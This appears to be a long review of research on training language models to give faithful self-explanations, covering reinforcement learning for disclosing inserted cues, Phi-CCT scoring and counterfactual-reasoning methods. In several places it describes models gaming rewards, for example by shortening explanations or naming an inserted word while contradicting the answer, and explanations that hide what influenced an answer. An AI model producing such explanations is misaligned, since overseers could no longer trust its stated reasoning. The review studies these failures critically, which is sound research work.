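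The researchers used two kinds of insertion. The first was a random word, usually an adjective or adverb, placed where the grammar allows it. They generated several versions of each sentence and kept the one a language model rated most natural. The second was an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C".

### Phi-CCT

To score a whole dataset, Cheah and colleagues used Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether something influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* introduced Phi-CCT as a simpler version of the correlation test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, which measures influence by how much the answers' probabilities change. Phi-CCT needs only the answers, and it accounts for 92% of the variation in the older score.

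Suppose a model explains its answers to 100 questions with insertions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Insertion made no difference | 10 | 40 |

Phi-CCT multiplies the two kinds of agreement, subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1500 / 2500 = 0.6

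The average reward for these explanations is 0.8. A model that always mentioned the insertion would be right in the top row and wrong in the bottom one, so its average reward would be 0.5, the same as for a model that never mentioned it. Phi-CCT is undefined for both models because neither varies whether it mentions the insertion, but Cheah and colleagues count it as zero.

This protection depends on having equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions. Most random words don't change the answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, they changed a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers only 1.4% of the time on one common-sense dataset. A model that never mentioned them would earn the reward 98.6% of the time on that dataset. Cheah and colleagues therefore kept generating insertions until they had enough influential ones, then discarded the surplus harmless ones.

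Imbalance also distorts Phi-CCT. The model in the table mentions 80% of influential insertions and 20% of harmless ones. If only 1% of insertions were influential, the same mention rates would give a score of about 0.15, because mentions of harmless insertions would far outnumber mentions of influential ones. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a one-sided test that fails a model only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the reason. In contrast to Phi-CCT, this test gives a high score to a model whose answers rarely change, whatever its explanations mention.

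### Large gains that mostly stay close to the training data

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about sentence pairs and everyday social situations. The prompt already contained the model's answer, and the model wrote 16 explanations of it. Reinforcement learning then made the better-scoring explanations more likely. Each training run covered one type of insertion, used 6,000 examples, and took about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

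The table shows Phi-CCT on new questions from the training datasets and on two held-out datasets, StrategyQA and a test of common sense.

| Insertion and model | Before | After | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinions, Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

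With opinions, training generalised to held-out datasets, but strongly only for Qwen. With random words, both models ended close to zero. The paper's description of this generalisation as effective and consistent is therefore true only of opinions.

Training on one type of insertion did little for the other, except with Llama. In the detailed results, Llama scored 0.18 on random words after training on opinions, but only 0.06 on opinions after training on random words. The paper's text describes the transfer as going the other way, from random words to opinions, and takes it as a hint that Llama had learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences. That argument relied on random words being too arbitrary for a model to learn a fixed template, so the detailed results, if they are right, don't support it.

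Opinions may also be easier than random words because they offer a clue that random words don't. The suggested answer is always wrong, so the opinion probably changed the model's answer if the two match, and probably didn't otherwise. The model can see its own answer when it writes the explanation, so it could score well by naming the teacher whenever it had agreed with the teacher. Anyone else who read the prompt and the answer could do the same. Such a mention would still be useful to a reader, but it wouldn't require the model to have privileged access to its own reasoning. Cheah and colleagues don't report how well this rule would score by itself.

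### Detection without disclosure

The researchers also used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between Qwen's predictions and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. On held-out datasets, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13.

These figures come from the detailed results, because the text appears to contain a copying error. For opinions, it lists the same scores for supervised training as for reinforcement learning (0.664 for Llama, 0.607 for Qwen and 0.691 on held-out data). Llama's detailed results also look mislabelled. The version trained on random words scores 0.62 on opinions but 0.11 on random words, and the version trained on opinions also scores higher on the type it wasn't trained on. Qwen's results are therefore safer to rely on.

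When the supervised models had to explain an answer in words, they often failed to name the influence they had learned to detect. Some wrote generic statements that the word had not affected the decision. Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches models to detect an influence but not to disclose it, while reinforcement learning teaches them to do both.

That conclusion is probably too broad, because the two experiments differed in more than the training method. The supervised models trained on one-word answers, while the others trained on explanations. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised training might also have taught the models to stop writing early. Verbalization finetuning used supervised training on written reasoning, and its models did learn to mention the influence of cues. A narrower conclusion is that a model can learn to answer a question about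 its own behaviour without using that ability when it explains itself.

### What a word search accepts

Cheah and colleagues checked whether models gamed the reward by writing less, to avoid naming a harmless insertion by accident, or by copying large parts of the prompt, to be sure of including an influential one. Explanations did get shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. The researchers call this a risk-averse strategy and warn that shorter explanations may leave out context that a person needs. But when models correctly mentioned an influential insertion, the share of their words that also appeared in the prompt did not rise significantly.

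Neither check tests what the explanation says about the insertion. In one of the paper's examples, an old man stands on the sidewalk in front of a building, and the question is whether he is napping at a house. Qwen answered no. When the prompt added that a friend had chosen C, "maybe", Qwen switched to C. After training on opinions, it explained that the description doesn't mention a nap or a house, then added that the friend's answer was correct. This explanation earned the full reward, though it says only that the friend was right, not that the friend's answer caused the switch. CST's test is harder because its simulator would have to infer from the explanation that Qwen would have answered differently without the friend's answer.

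An explanation can be rewarded without supporting the answer. Llama was asked what Remy, who is giving directions in a hurry, will want to do next. When "tutorially" was inserted into one option, Llama switched to a different one, which was to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation said that Remy would carry on without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This contradicts the answer, but it got the full reward because it mentions the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* had warned that illogical explanations could pass this kind of test. An explanation can also pass by naming the influential word and calling it irrelevant.

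The search also rejects some good explanations. When the inserted word was "smilingly", the untrained Qwen wrote that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", which the original description hadn't mentioned. The search is meant to recognise different forms of a word, but it missed this one, so the reward was 0. Another version of Qwen copied "smilingly" exactly and got 1. Using a language model to judge mentions might help with such cases, but early results in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* suggest that it could introduce other errors.

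### Influence measured on the untrained model

Cheah and colleagues measured each insertion's influence on the answer once, before training, and used the resulting labels throughout. Training changes the model, so the labels can become outdated. An insertion that used to change the answer may no longer do so, but the model is still rewarded for naming it.

Fixed labels block the shortcut of becoming immune to insertions and never mentioning them, since half of the labels would still require a mention. But if training moves the model's answers towards the old labels, influence and mention will agree more often even if the explanations do not improve. The researchers say this behaviour drift may account for part of their gain. They did not measure how much the answers changed, or whether the models became less accurate.

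How serious this is depends on which answers were used for the final scores, and the paper is inconsistent about that. One passage says the evaluation used the trained model's current answers, so drift could have raised Phi-CCT. Another says it used the original answers. If so, drift could not have raised the score, but the score would measure how well the trained model explains the untrained model's decisions. The paper's worked examples fit the second account better, because the trained and untrained models give the same answers in them.

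Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that explanations trained on old labels can still follow a model's changed answers if training also keeps those answers close to the original ones, as a later section describes.

### Imitating constructed explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used supervised training on explanations built from the model's own behaviour. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its chosen label fell (the word's comprehensiveness score). They then based explanations in three styles on the most influential word. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the first style names "hate", the second gives the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the third changes it to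 "I love waking up early".

An explanation counts as faithful if making the edit it implies changes the model's answer. This test is one-sided, but most of the experiments allowed only one word per explanation, so a model couldn't pass by listing everything. The researchers trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 constructed explanations per task and style. They mixed in 10,000 of its original training examples to limit forgetting. For the 13-billion-parameter version on tweets labelled positive or negative, the share of faithful explanations was:

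| Style | Before | Constructed examples | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 30.4% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 30.4% | 20.4% |
| Replace it to change the label | 30.3% | 43.5% | 59.5% |

Even the constructed explanations failed the test more than half the time, partly because changing one word often isn't enough to change the answer. Across both models, three tasks and three styles, training raised the score in 15 of 18 cases. Training on the correct labels for the tasks had little effect or made the explanations less faithful.

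Training on one style of explanation also tended to help with the others. After learning to name influential words in tweets, the larger model became better at blanking them out and at replacing them. These styles have different formats, so the model can't only have memorised one. All three require finding the same word, which may be why the skill transferred here but not from Cheah and colleagues' yes-or-no questions to written explanations. Transfer to new tasks was reliable only for naming words, where training on tweets raised the score by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news topics.

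Doi and colleagues checked whether the model was using a fixed trick by listing the words that appeared most often in faithful explanations. These included "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Putin" and "Google" for news. The model had therefore adapted its explanations to the task. But a person who had never seen the model would probably choose similar words, so the list doesn't show that the model used knowledge of itself.

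The larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after training to name words, although the paper reports no significant drop in accuracy. If the model became less confident in its answers, removing one word may change them more easily, which would raise the faithfulness score without better explanations. This can't account for all the gains. On tweets, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%, and the smaller model lost as much accuracy on news topics as the larger one while its faithfulness score fell. Counting how often removing a random word changes the trained model's answer would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of word.

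## Making the answer depend on the stated reasoning

Cheah and colleagues trained models to report what had changed an answer, without trying to change how the models reached their answers. Other researchers train for the second sense of causal faithfulness, in which the explanation is a cause of the answer. They edit the explanation and train the model to change its answer accordingly.

### An agent that has to read its own messages

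Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, trained an agent to move around a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a nonsense name, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent can read only by going in and looking at the duck. The agent starts in the central room with an instruction, for example to collect the gavagai, and earns a reward if it touches the right duck. It then returns to the central room for a new instruction. Each time, there is a 10% chance that the ducks' names are reshuffled, so the agent has to remember which duck is where and notice when this changes.

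The explanation is a message listing which room the agent thinks each duck is in. A decoder, a small network trained on the ducks' true locations, produces the message from the agent's memory. An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful, because the agent never reads the message. Roy and colleagues fed the message back to the agent as an input, but this made very little difference. The agent's memory already held everything in the message, so the agent could ignore the message.

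Their solution was to erase the memory. In training, they reset it to its state at the start of the episode, which left the agent with only its latest message and what it could currently observe. They tried three objectives. One simply rewards the agent for finding the right ducks after the reset. The other two use recorded episodes and minimise one of these quantities:

memory reconstruction: ‖m̃ − m‖²

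policy distillation: sum over the following steps of KL(π ‖ π̃)

Here m and π are the agent's memory and action probabilities without the reset, and m̃ and π̃ are the same quantities after a reset. KL again measures the gap between two sets of probabilities.

To test the agents, the researchers inserted a message that placed the requested duck in a random room and checked whether the agent went there. Agents went there far more often with any of the three objectives than with the two simpler decoders. When the messages were sentences about a single duck, the reward-based version still worked best and policy distillation worked moderately well, but memory reconstruction either disrupted learning or had no useful effect. Without inserted messages, the ordinary decoder's reports matched the agent's next move about as well as the others did, and only the intervention showed that the agent wasn't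 using them.

The test also erases the agent's memory, which Roy and colleagues list as a limitation. It therefore shows how a message affects an agent that has little other information, while in normal use the agent has its memory and may rely on it. But erasing the memory encourages complete messages, since the agent loses anything the message omits. Complete messages are feasible with four ducks, but in a more complex environment a message could not contain everything that matters to the agent's behaviour.

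### Training a model to follow a wrong argument

A language model can ignore its written reasoning for a similar reason, because the question is still in front of it. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tested this by giving models a question with the reasoning for a different one. For example, the question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, but the reasoning explains that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. They measured the indirect effect:

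IE = accuracy with the original reasoning − accuracy with the altered reasoning

GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its indirect effect was 21 points, compared with 56 for ChatGPT. GPT-4 often identified the altered steps as mistakes and still solved the problem correctly, which lowered its score, so the lower score doesn't necessarily make it the worse reasoner.

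Paul and colleagues' training method, FRODO, uses two small models. One writes the reasoning, after preference training that favours correct reasoning over wrong or irrelevant reasoning. The other reads the question and the reasoning, and answers. Apart from the weights on each term, the second model minimises

−log P(y | x, r) − log P(y′ | x, r′) + max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)])

Here x is the question, r is correct reasoning and y the correct answer, r′ is reasoning that leads to a wrong answer y′, and h is the model's raw score for an answer. The first term trains the model to give the right answer after correct reasoning, and the second to give the wrong answer after wrong reasoning. The third requires the right answer to score at least one point higher with the correct reasoning than with the wrong reasoning. (The paper prints a plus sign before the bracketed difference. That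 would reward the opposite of what the text describes, so it is probably a misprint.)

One test question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. In the altered reasoning, the party has registered there and people who live in England can vote in American elections. Under FRODO's second term, the model should then answer yes. GPT-4 still answered no, which counts as unfaithful on this test.

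The table shows the indirect effect, in points, for a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on StrategyQA and on QuaRel, a dataset about everyday physical relationships. All versions received reasoning written by GPT-4.

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the second term | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the third term | 36.2 | 30.6 |

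These gains are modest, and some of them may not come from the model following wrong reasoning more often. The indirect effect is a fall in accuracy, so it can also rise if the model makes better use of correct reasoning. FRODO did make the model more accurate, reaching 82.1% on StrategyQA with reasoning from FRODO's own first model, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Paul and colleagues also noticed that the reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to copy it. An answer copied from the last line depends on the text, but not on the argument before it. FRODO's explanations helped a simulator more than those from other methods, but the formula given for that test leaves out Hase and colleagues' adjustment for explanations that reveal the answer.

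*SCOTT* (2023) had already trained a model to give a wrong answer when the reasoning led to one. It started each prompt with the keyword "Factual" or "Counterfactual" to avoid confusing the model. With these keywords, a model could follow the reasoning only in prompts marked "Counterfactual" and otherwise answer from the question alone.

### Swapping a minus for a plus

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, corrupt reasoning that the model has written itself. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), swaps an operator in the reasoning and compares the model's answer probabilities before and after. The loss is

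−log p(correct answer | x, T) − λ KL( p(answer | x, T) ‖ p(answer | x, T′) )

where T is the original reasoning, T′ is the corrupted version and λ is usually 0.5. The second term lowers the loss when the probabilities move apart. CSR applies it only if an automatic checker accepts the original reasoning and rejects the edited one.

Suppose a baker has 20 rolls and sells 8, and the model has written "20 − 8". CSR changes this to "20 + 8". In the paper's version of this sum, a model with ordinary training still answered 12, while the CSR model answered 28. With invented probabilities, the second term works like this:

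| | 12 | 28 | 160 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the models, before the swap | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Model that ignores the swap | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Model that follows the swap | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.46 |
| Model that multiplies instead | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.46 |

With λ at 0.5, the loss falls by 1.23 for both of the last two models because CSR rewards any move away from the answer 12, even to 160, which doesn't follow from either version of the reasoning. FRODO's second term is stricter because it specifies which answer should follow, just as the duck test checks for one particular room.

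Akter and colleagues' main score, the share of correctly answered questions on which corrupting the reasoning changes the answer, has the same weakness. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents) and ProofWriter (logic problems).

| Training | GSM8K | HotpotQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4% | 25.1% | 19.8% |
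| Reward model that grades each step | 52.3% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| CSR | 85.1% | 84.6% | 82.3% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CSR lowered accuracy by less than one point on each dataset, and the efficient version of the method added only 8.7% overhead to training. The gain was smaller on open-ended questions that required looking up passages, where the score rose from 18.3% to 34.9%. In January 2026 the researchers retitled the paper *Causal Consistency Regularization*, and they now recommend the method in its abstract for structured domains such as mathematics, formal logic and code.

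Some of the figures behind CSR's results are surprising. Akter and colleagues report 81.3% accuracy on GSM8K for Llama 2 after ordinary fine-tuning, while Paul and colleagues got 17.8% from the 7-billion-parameter version. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so CSR's results need replication.

### Reacting to the corruption itself

A model could also get a high score by learning to recognise damaged reasoning and then giving a different answer. To address this risk, Akter and colleagues replaced fixed swaps with a small editing network, which learns to make short edits that break the reasoning and have a large effect on the answer. The score on GSM8K was 71.3% with fixed swaps and 85.1% with the editor. They take the increase as a sign that the editor prevents gaming, but gaming could also raise this score.

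Their other checks are more informative. After training only on arithmetic swaps, the model changed its answer in 71.4% of cases when the edit altered a comparison sign, compared with 12.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, so it hadn't just memorised the arithmetic symbols. It also didn't react to every change in wording. On biomedical questions, its answer stayed the same after 86.2% of paraphrases and similar harmless edits, up from 65.8%.

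However, a model that had learned to detect errors would also pass both checks, because a changed comparison sign is an error and a paraphrase is not. To distinguish such a model from one that follows its reasoning, researchers could count how often the new answer is the one the corrupted reasoning implies, such as 28.

An unchanged answer can also reflect sound reasoning. If a model has solved a problem in two ways, an error in one shouldn't change its answer, but CSR penalises the model for keeping it. Akter and colleagues found such redundant reasoning in 4.7% of GSM8K questions and 7.3% of HotpotQA questions, and propose corrupting two or three operators at once. This raises the score, but it also trains the model to abandon a correct answer it had good reason to keep.

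*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupted single steps and let the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning, so it could recover. The paper estimated each step's importance by whether corrupting that step made a successful attempt fail. Removing the dispensable steps raised average importance across ten questions from 0.41 to 0.88, so many of the original steps were either redundant or repairable. CSR takes the answer immediately after the corrupted reasoning, so the model can't write a repair.

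### Causes that the text leaves out

A model can follow its reasoning and still leave out why it reasoned that way, as the small model in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study seemed to do. Training for dependence would not reveal this. If the model that answered Hohokam took its answer from its argument about maize and squash, editing the argument to favour Mississippian would change the answer, so the model would pass a test of dependence even though its argument never mentions the professor. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

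The words might not have their ordinary meaning either. If the duck-hunting agent had learned its messages from reward alone, it could have used "red room" to mean the blue one and still found its ducks, as long as it did so consistently. Roy and colleagues prevent this by training the messages on the ducks' true locations. FRODO's first model learns from reasoning written by GPT-3, and CSR's checker tests whether the steps are valid. These safeguards tie the text to facts or to normal usage, but none checks whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

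### Whether explanations can remain causes

Supporters of this approach argue that people should be able to trust an explanation because the system acts on it. Akter and colleagues write that in science, medicine and engineering, the reasoning that models present "must be the reasoning they use". Roy and colleagues add that anyone can check such an explanation by changing it and watching what the system does. This check is especially useful in unfamiliar situations, where a decoder's past accuracy may be a poor guide.

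Mayne and colleagues accept that explanations seem more faithful when the answer depends on them, but call relying on this "useful, but unsustainable". They expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning in a single forward pass (one run through the network, with nothing written down), so that answers depend less often on the stated explanation. They therefore argue that researchers should aim for explanations that are accurate whether or not the answer depends on them.

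Training might keep the answer dependent on the stated reasoning, as CSR tries to do, even when the model didn't need that reasoning to find the answer. For example, a model that can work out 12 without writing anything could settle on it first, write "20 − 8", and then take its answer from the text. The dependence is more meaningful on problems too hard to solve without written steps. Fewer of today's tasks will be that hard for more capable models, though people may also give those models harder tasks.

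Paul and colleagues' results don't settle whether dependence declines with capability. GPT-4 depended less on its reasoning than ChatGPT did on GSM8K, but more on StrategyQA, where its indirect effect was 40 points and ChatGPT's was 15. Dependence didn't increase with problem length either. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the indirect effect on GSM8K fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step ones. But the indirect effect can't be higher than the model's accuracy with the original reasoning, so it may have fallen simply because the longer problems were harder.

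## Training models to report the effects of interventions on themselves

Researchers learn a fact about how a model works each time they edit its prompt or activations and rerun it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used thousands of these facts as correct answers to train language models to state the result of an experiment without running it. MIT CSAIL calls methods of this kind "introspective interpretability" in *Introspective Interpretability*, a post about the same line of work.

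The training needs no simulator to reward the explanations and no word search. The explainer receives a question q about the target model and learns to reproduce the recorded answer e by minimising

−log p(e | q)

The target model stays fixed, and the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target or of some other model.

### How the labels are made

Li and colleagues used three kinds of label. The first is a feature description, which states what kind of text activates a sparse-autoencoder feature. They insert the feature's vector into the explainer's prompt in place of a word, as Pepper and colleagues do with their adapters, and the explainer has to describe the feature. For a feature that activates on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of automatically generated descriptions. These descriptions leave out the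 feature's effect on the model, which is also the main gap in the simulation score.

Labels for activation patching come from interventions. Activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to check neuron descriptions, copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. For example, a model given "Paris is the capital of" answers France. The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of" and paste the activation at "Rome" over the activation at "Paris" in the first run. If the model now answers Italy, the activation at that position helped to determine the country.

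Li and colleagues patched about a quarter of the layers at a time, because patching a single layer changed the answer too rarely. The explainer receives the sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted vector, and predicts whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. Most patches don't change the answer, so the researchers balanced the examples to stop the explainer from scoring well by always predicting no change.

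Input ablation removes part of the prompt, here a hint attached to a multiple-choice exam question. The explainer predicts how the target model's answer would change without the hint, which turns the planted-cue test into a training task. Qwen3-8B received hints such as "The answer is B". The hints for Llama-3.1-8B instead gave the answer to a "previous, unrelated question", because the researchers needed enough cases where the hint changed the answer and enough where it didn't.

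### Learning from faulty descriptions

Llama-3.1-8B needed few labels to learn to describe its own features. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of those available, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features with the same number of labels, reached only 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower than Llama's. Copying the description of the most similar labelled feature needed about a hundred times as many labels to match Llama.

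The trained Llama's explanations also got higher simulation scores than the labels it had learned from, which shows that some of those labels were poor. For example, one feature activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label described technical terms about computational processes, while the trained Llama correctly described phrases that express comparison or contrast.

To see how often this happened, the researchers examined 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had scored zero when comparing them with the labels. About 44% of these scores were due to bad labels and 11% to errors by GPT-4.1-mini. In another 18%, the feature fired too rarely for anyone to describe it well. Only about 27% were due to mistakes by the explainer. But the researchers checked only zero scores, so they would have missed cases where the explainer had learned to repeat a common labelling error,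 because those descriptions would get high scores.

### A model explaining itself against a model explaining another

Accurate explanations don't show that a model has privileged access to itself, because another model might learn to give the same ones. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from one's training data alone. The corresponding test is to train two explainers on the same data about a target model, starting one from the target and the other from a different model. If the first is more accurate, it must be using something that wasn't in the data.

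The table shows how often the explainers got the whole answer right, both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Target model | Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen | Llama | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama | Llama | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama | Qwen | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama | Llama, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

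Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. This pattern matters more than the size of any one gap, because if Qwen were simply the better explainer, it would also have explained Llama better than Llama did. The untrained models were nearly useless as explainers. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about two-thirds of the test set.

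This advantage may have a simple source, though. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without a hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn Qwen's knowledge and mistakes from examples. The patching results support this explanation. Li and colleagues retrained the explainers without showing them the inserted vector, which should be the best evidence of what a patch will do. Qwen's score at explaining itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama scored at explaining Qwen with the vector. Llama scored 45.2% at explaining itself without the vector, above the 41.7% that Qwen scored at explaining Llama with it. So at least half of each model's lead doesn't depend on reading the patched activation. It probably comes from knowing what the target would say without a patch and learning which positions tend to matter.

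A model's advantage in describing its own features extends to closely related models. Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, described the target's features about as well as the target did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did considerably worse. In the same test on Google's Gemma 2, the chat version described the base version's features better than the base version did, averaging 57% against 43%.

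A feature's vector has meaning only in the internal coordinates of the model it came from, so a model with very different coordinates must first learn to translate it. Giving the 70-billion-parameter Llama a head start on that translation made its descriptions of whole activations 2.7 times as good. An explainer that shares the target's coordinates is useful in practice, but sharing coordinates is a weaker kind of self-knowledge than "privileged access" suggests.

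*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines earlier experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the word embeddings of the input did as well as the models. When the labels were scrambled to break their link with the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. The models could therefore have been predicting the labels from the text rather than from their own hidden states.

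Li and colleagues' comparison is better protected against this, since both explainers see the same text and a label that depends on the text alone should favour neither. But Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A language model uses its hidden states for everything it does, including tasks nobody would call introspection, such as judging the sentiment of a review. They would also want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, rather than only using them. By that standard, a model that answers a question silently and then reports the answer hasn't introspected, even if its report is accurate.

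*Would this change your answer?* later tested the same pair of models on a wider range of behaviour and found no privileged access, as the next section explains.

### Labels from an earlier version of the model

Freezing the target model avoids behaviour drift, but a developer who wants one model to both answer questions and explain its answers can't freeze it. The model's behaviour may then change during training and leave the labels out of date, which may have happened to Cheah and colleagues. Guo and colleagues measured the drift and found that the explanations can stay accurate anyway.

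They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change if a cue disappeared from the prompt. The cue was a suggested answer to an exam question, an instruction that framed a Reddit story whose author the model had to judge, or a description of the user that might affect whether the model refused a request. All the labels came from the original model. The training loss was

average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) )

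The first average trains the explanations, as in Li and colleagues' method. The second is the behaviour regulariser, whose KL term penalises the model for changing its answers while it learns to explain them. Here x is an ordinary prompt, y is the response to it, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities, and p gives those of the model in training. In the main experiments, λ was 1.

The regulariser reduced drift but did not eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A to a question with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B either way. Removing the hint then changes the original model's answer but not the trained model's. The researchers found such disagreements on questions held out from training and checked which model's behaviour the trained model's explanations matched. The explanations matched its own current behaviour in 79% of the disagreements on exam questions,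 82% on Reddit stories and 63% on refusals.

Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Across all held-out exam questions, the model's explanations were right about its current behaviour 88% of the time and about the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though every training label described the original model. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and gpt-oss-20b.

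Without the regulariser, the pattern reversed, and explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The share of exam questions on which the model kept its original answers, both with and without the hint, fell to about 54%, compared with 86% with the regulariser. Almost all of the change was in its answers when the hint was present. Teaching the model to explain the influence of hints had changed how hints influenced it, even though it was never trained to answer differently. A small penalty prevented the reversal, with coupling appearing once λ reached about 0.005.

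In *Would this change your answer?*, a similar penalty also kept behaviour steady but did not make the model's predictions about itself more accurate.

### Evidence that the model isn't just imitating its labels

Guo and colleagues found that the trained model still gave a similar spread of answers, and that it was accurate both when the hint mattered and when it didn't. This is evidence against the explanation that training had simply made the model's behaviour easier to describe. If the model always gave the same answer, for example, "no change" would be correct every time.

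They also trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the trained model's new behaviour. It scored 78.5%, the same as the trained model scored when explaining the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. This was well below the 88% that the trained model scored when explaining itself. After training, the fresh copy also explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour described in its training labels.

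The researchers also tested the model with activation patching. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations between the two, first while the model answered and then while it explained, and measured how far each patch moved the answer and the explanation. Across positions in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser and about 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the explanation had come to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer.

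That result concerns the model's answer with the hint, but the explanation also has to say what the model would answer without it. When the researchers repeated the measurement for the no-hint answer, they found a clear correlation only when patching in one direction. They can't explain the asymmetry, although this version of the test is noisier because the patched tokens differ between the two prompts.

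The most persuasive test used questions with no right answer. Guo and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in an invented science, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a crystal, and taught the model arbitrary answers to them without any explanations. They continued explanation training only on the ordinary exam questions, where they also applied the regulariser. The model then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how removing a hint would affect its answers to the invented questions.

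On new invented questions, the model still reached 79.8%. Without a hint, its answers were spread almost evenly over the four options, so an outsider who knew nothing about the model would have had little basis for predicting them. A version of the model that had never seen the invented science predicted the answers only at chance. The model can't have been imitating old labels, because none covered this material. It must have learned a procedure that it can apply to whatever it now believes.

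The model most likely follows the procedure suggested above for Li and colleagues' explainers, working out its answer without the hint and comparing that with its answer given the hint. Running this procedure on the current weights yields a report about the current model, whichever version supplied the training labels. This makes coupling less mysterious and explains why it could be useful. A person who wants to know whether a hint affected an answer needs the comparison to be right, whether or not the model "knows" that it is looking at itself. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model has metacognitive awareness.

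They also mixed in more ordinary kinds of training, including real user conversations, warm and empathetic replies that make models more sycophantic, and examples of blunt refusals. In all four combinations they tried, the explanations changed to match the new behaviour without new labels. They checked the general abilities of two models, and one scored about five points lower on school mathematics and nearly seven lower on a test of truthfulness. The added web text could have caused these drops as easily as the explanation training.

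### When coupling breaks down

Guo and colleagues hypothesize that coupling depends on the labels staying close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they generated new labels from the current model at every step and replaced a fixed share with false ones. When 70% or more of the labels were correct, the model explained its own behaviour better than it explained the original model's. When 60% or fewer were correct, its explanations stopped matching the behaviour of either model.

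The upper half of that result is unsurprising, because the correct labels in this experiment described the current model. The collapse is more informative, but 60% isn't a general limit, because the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each training update) five times higher than usual. They raised it because false labels did little damage at the usual rate.

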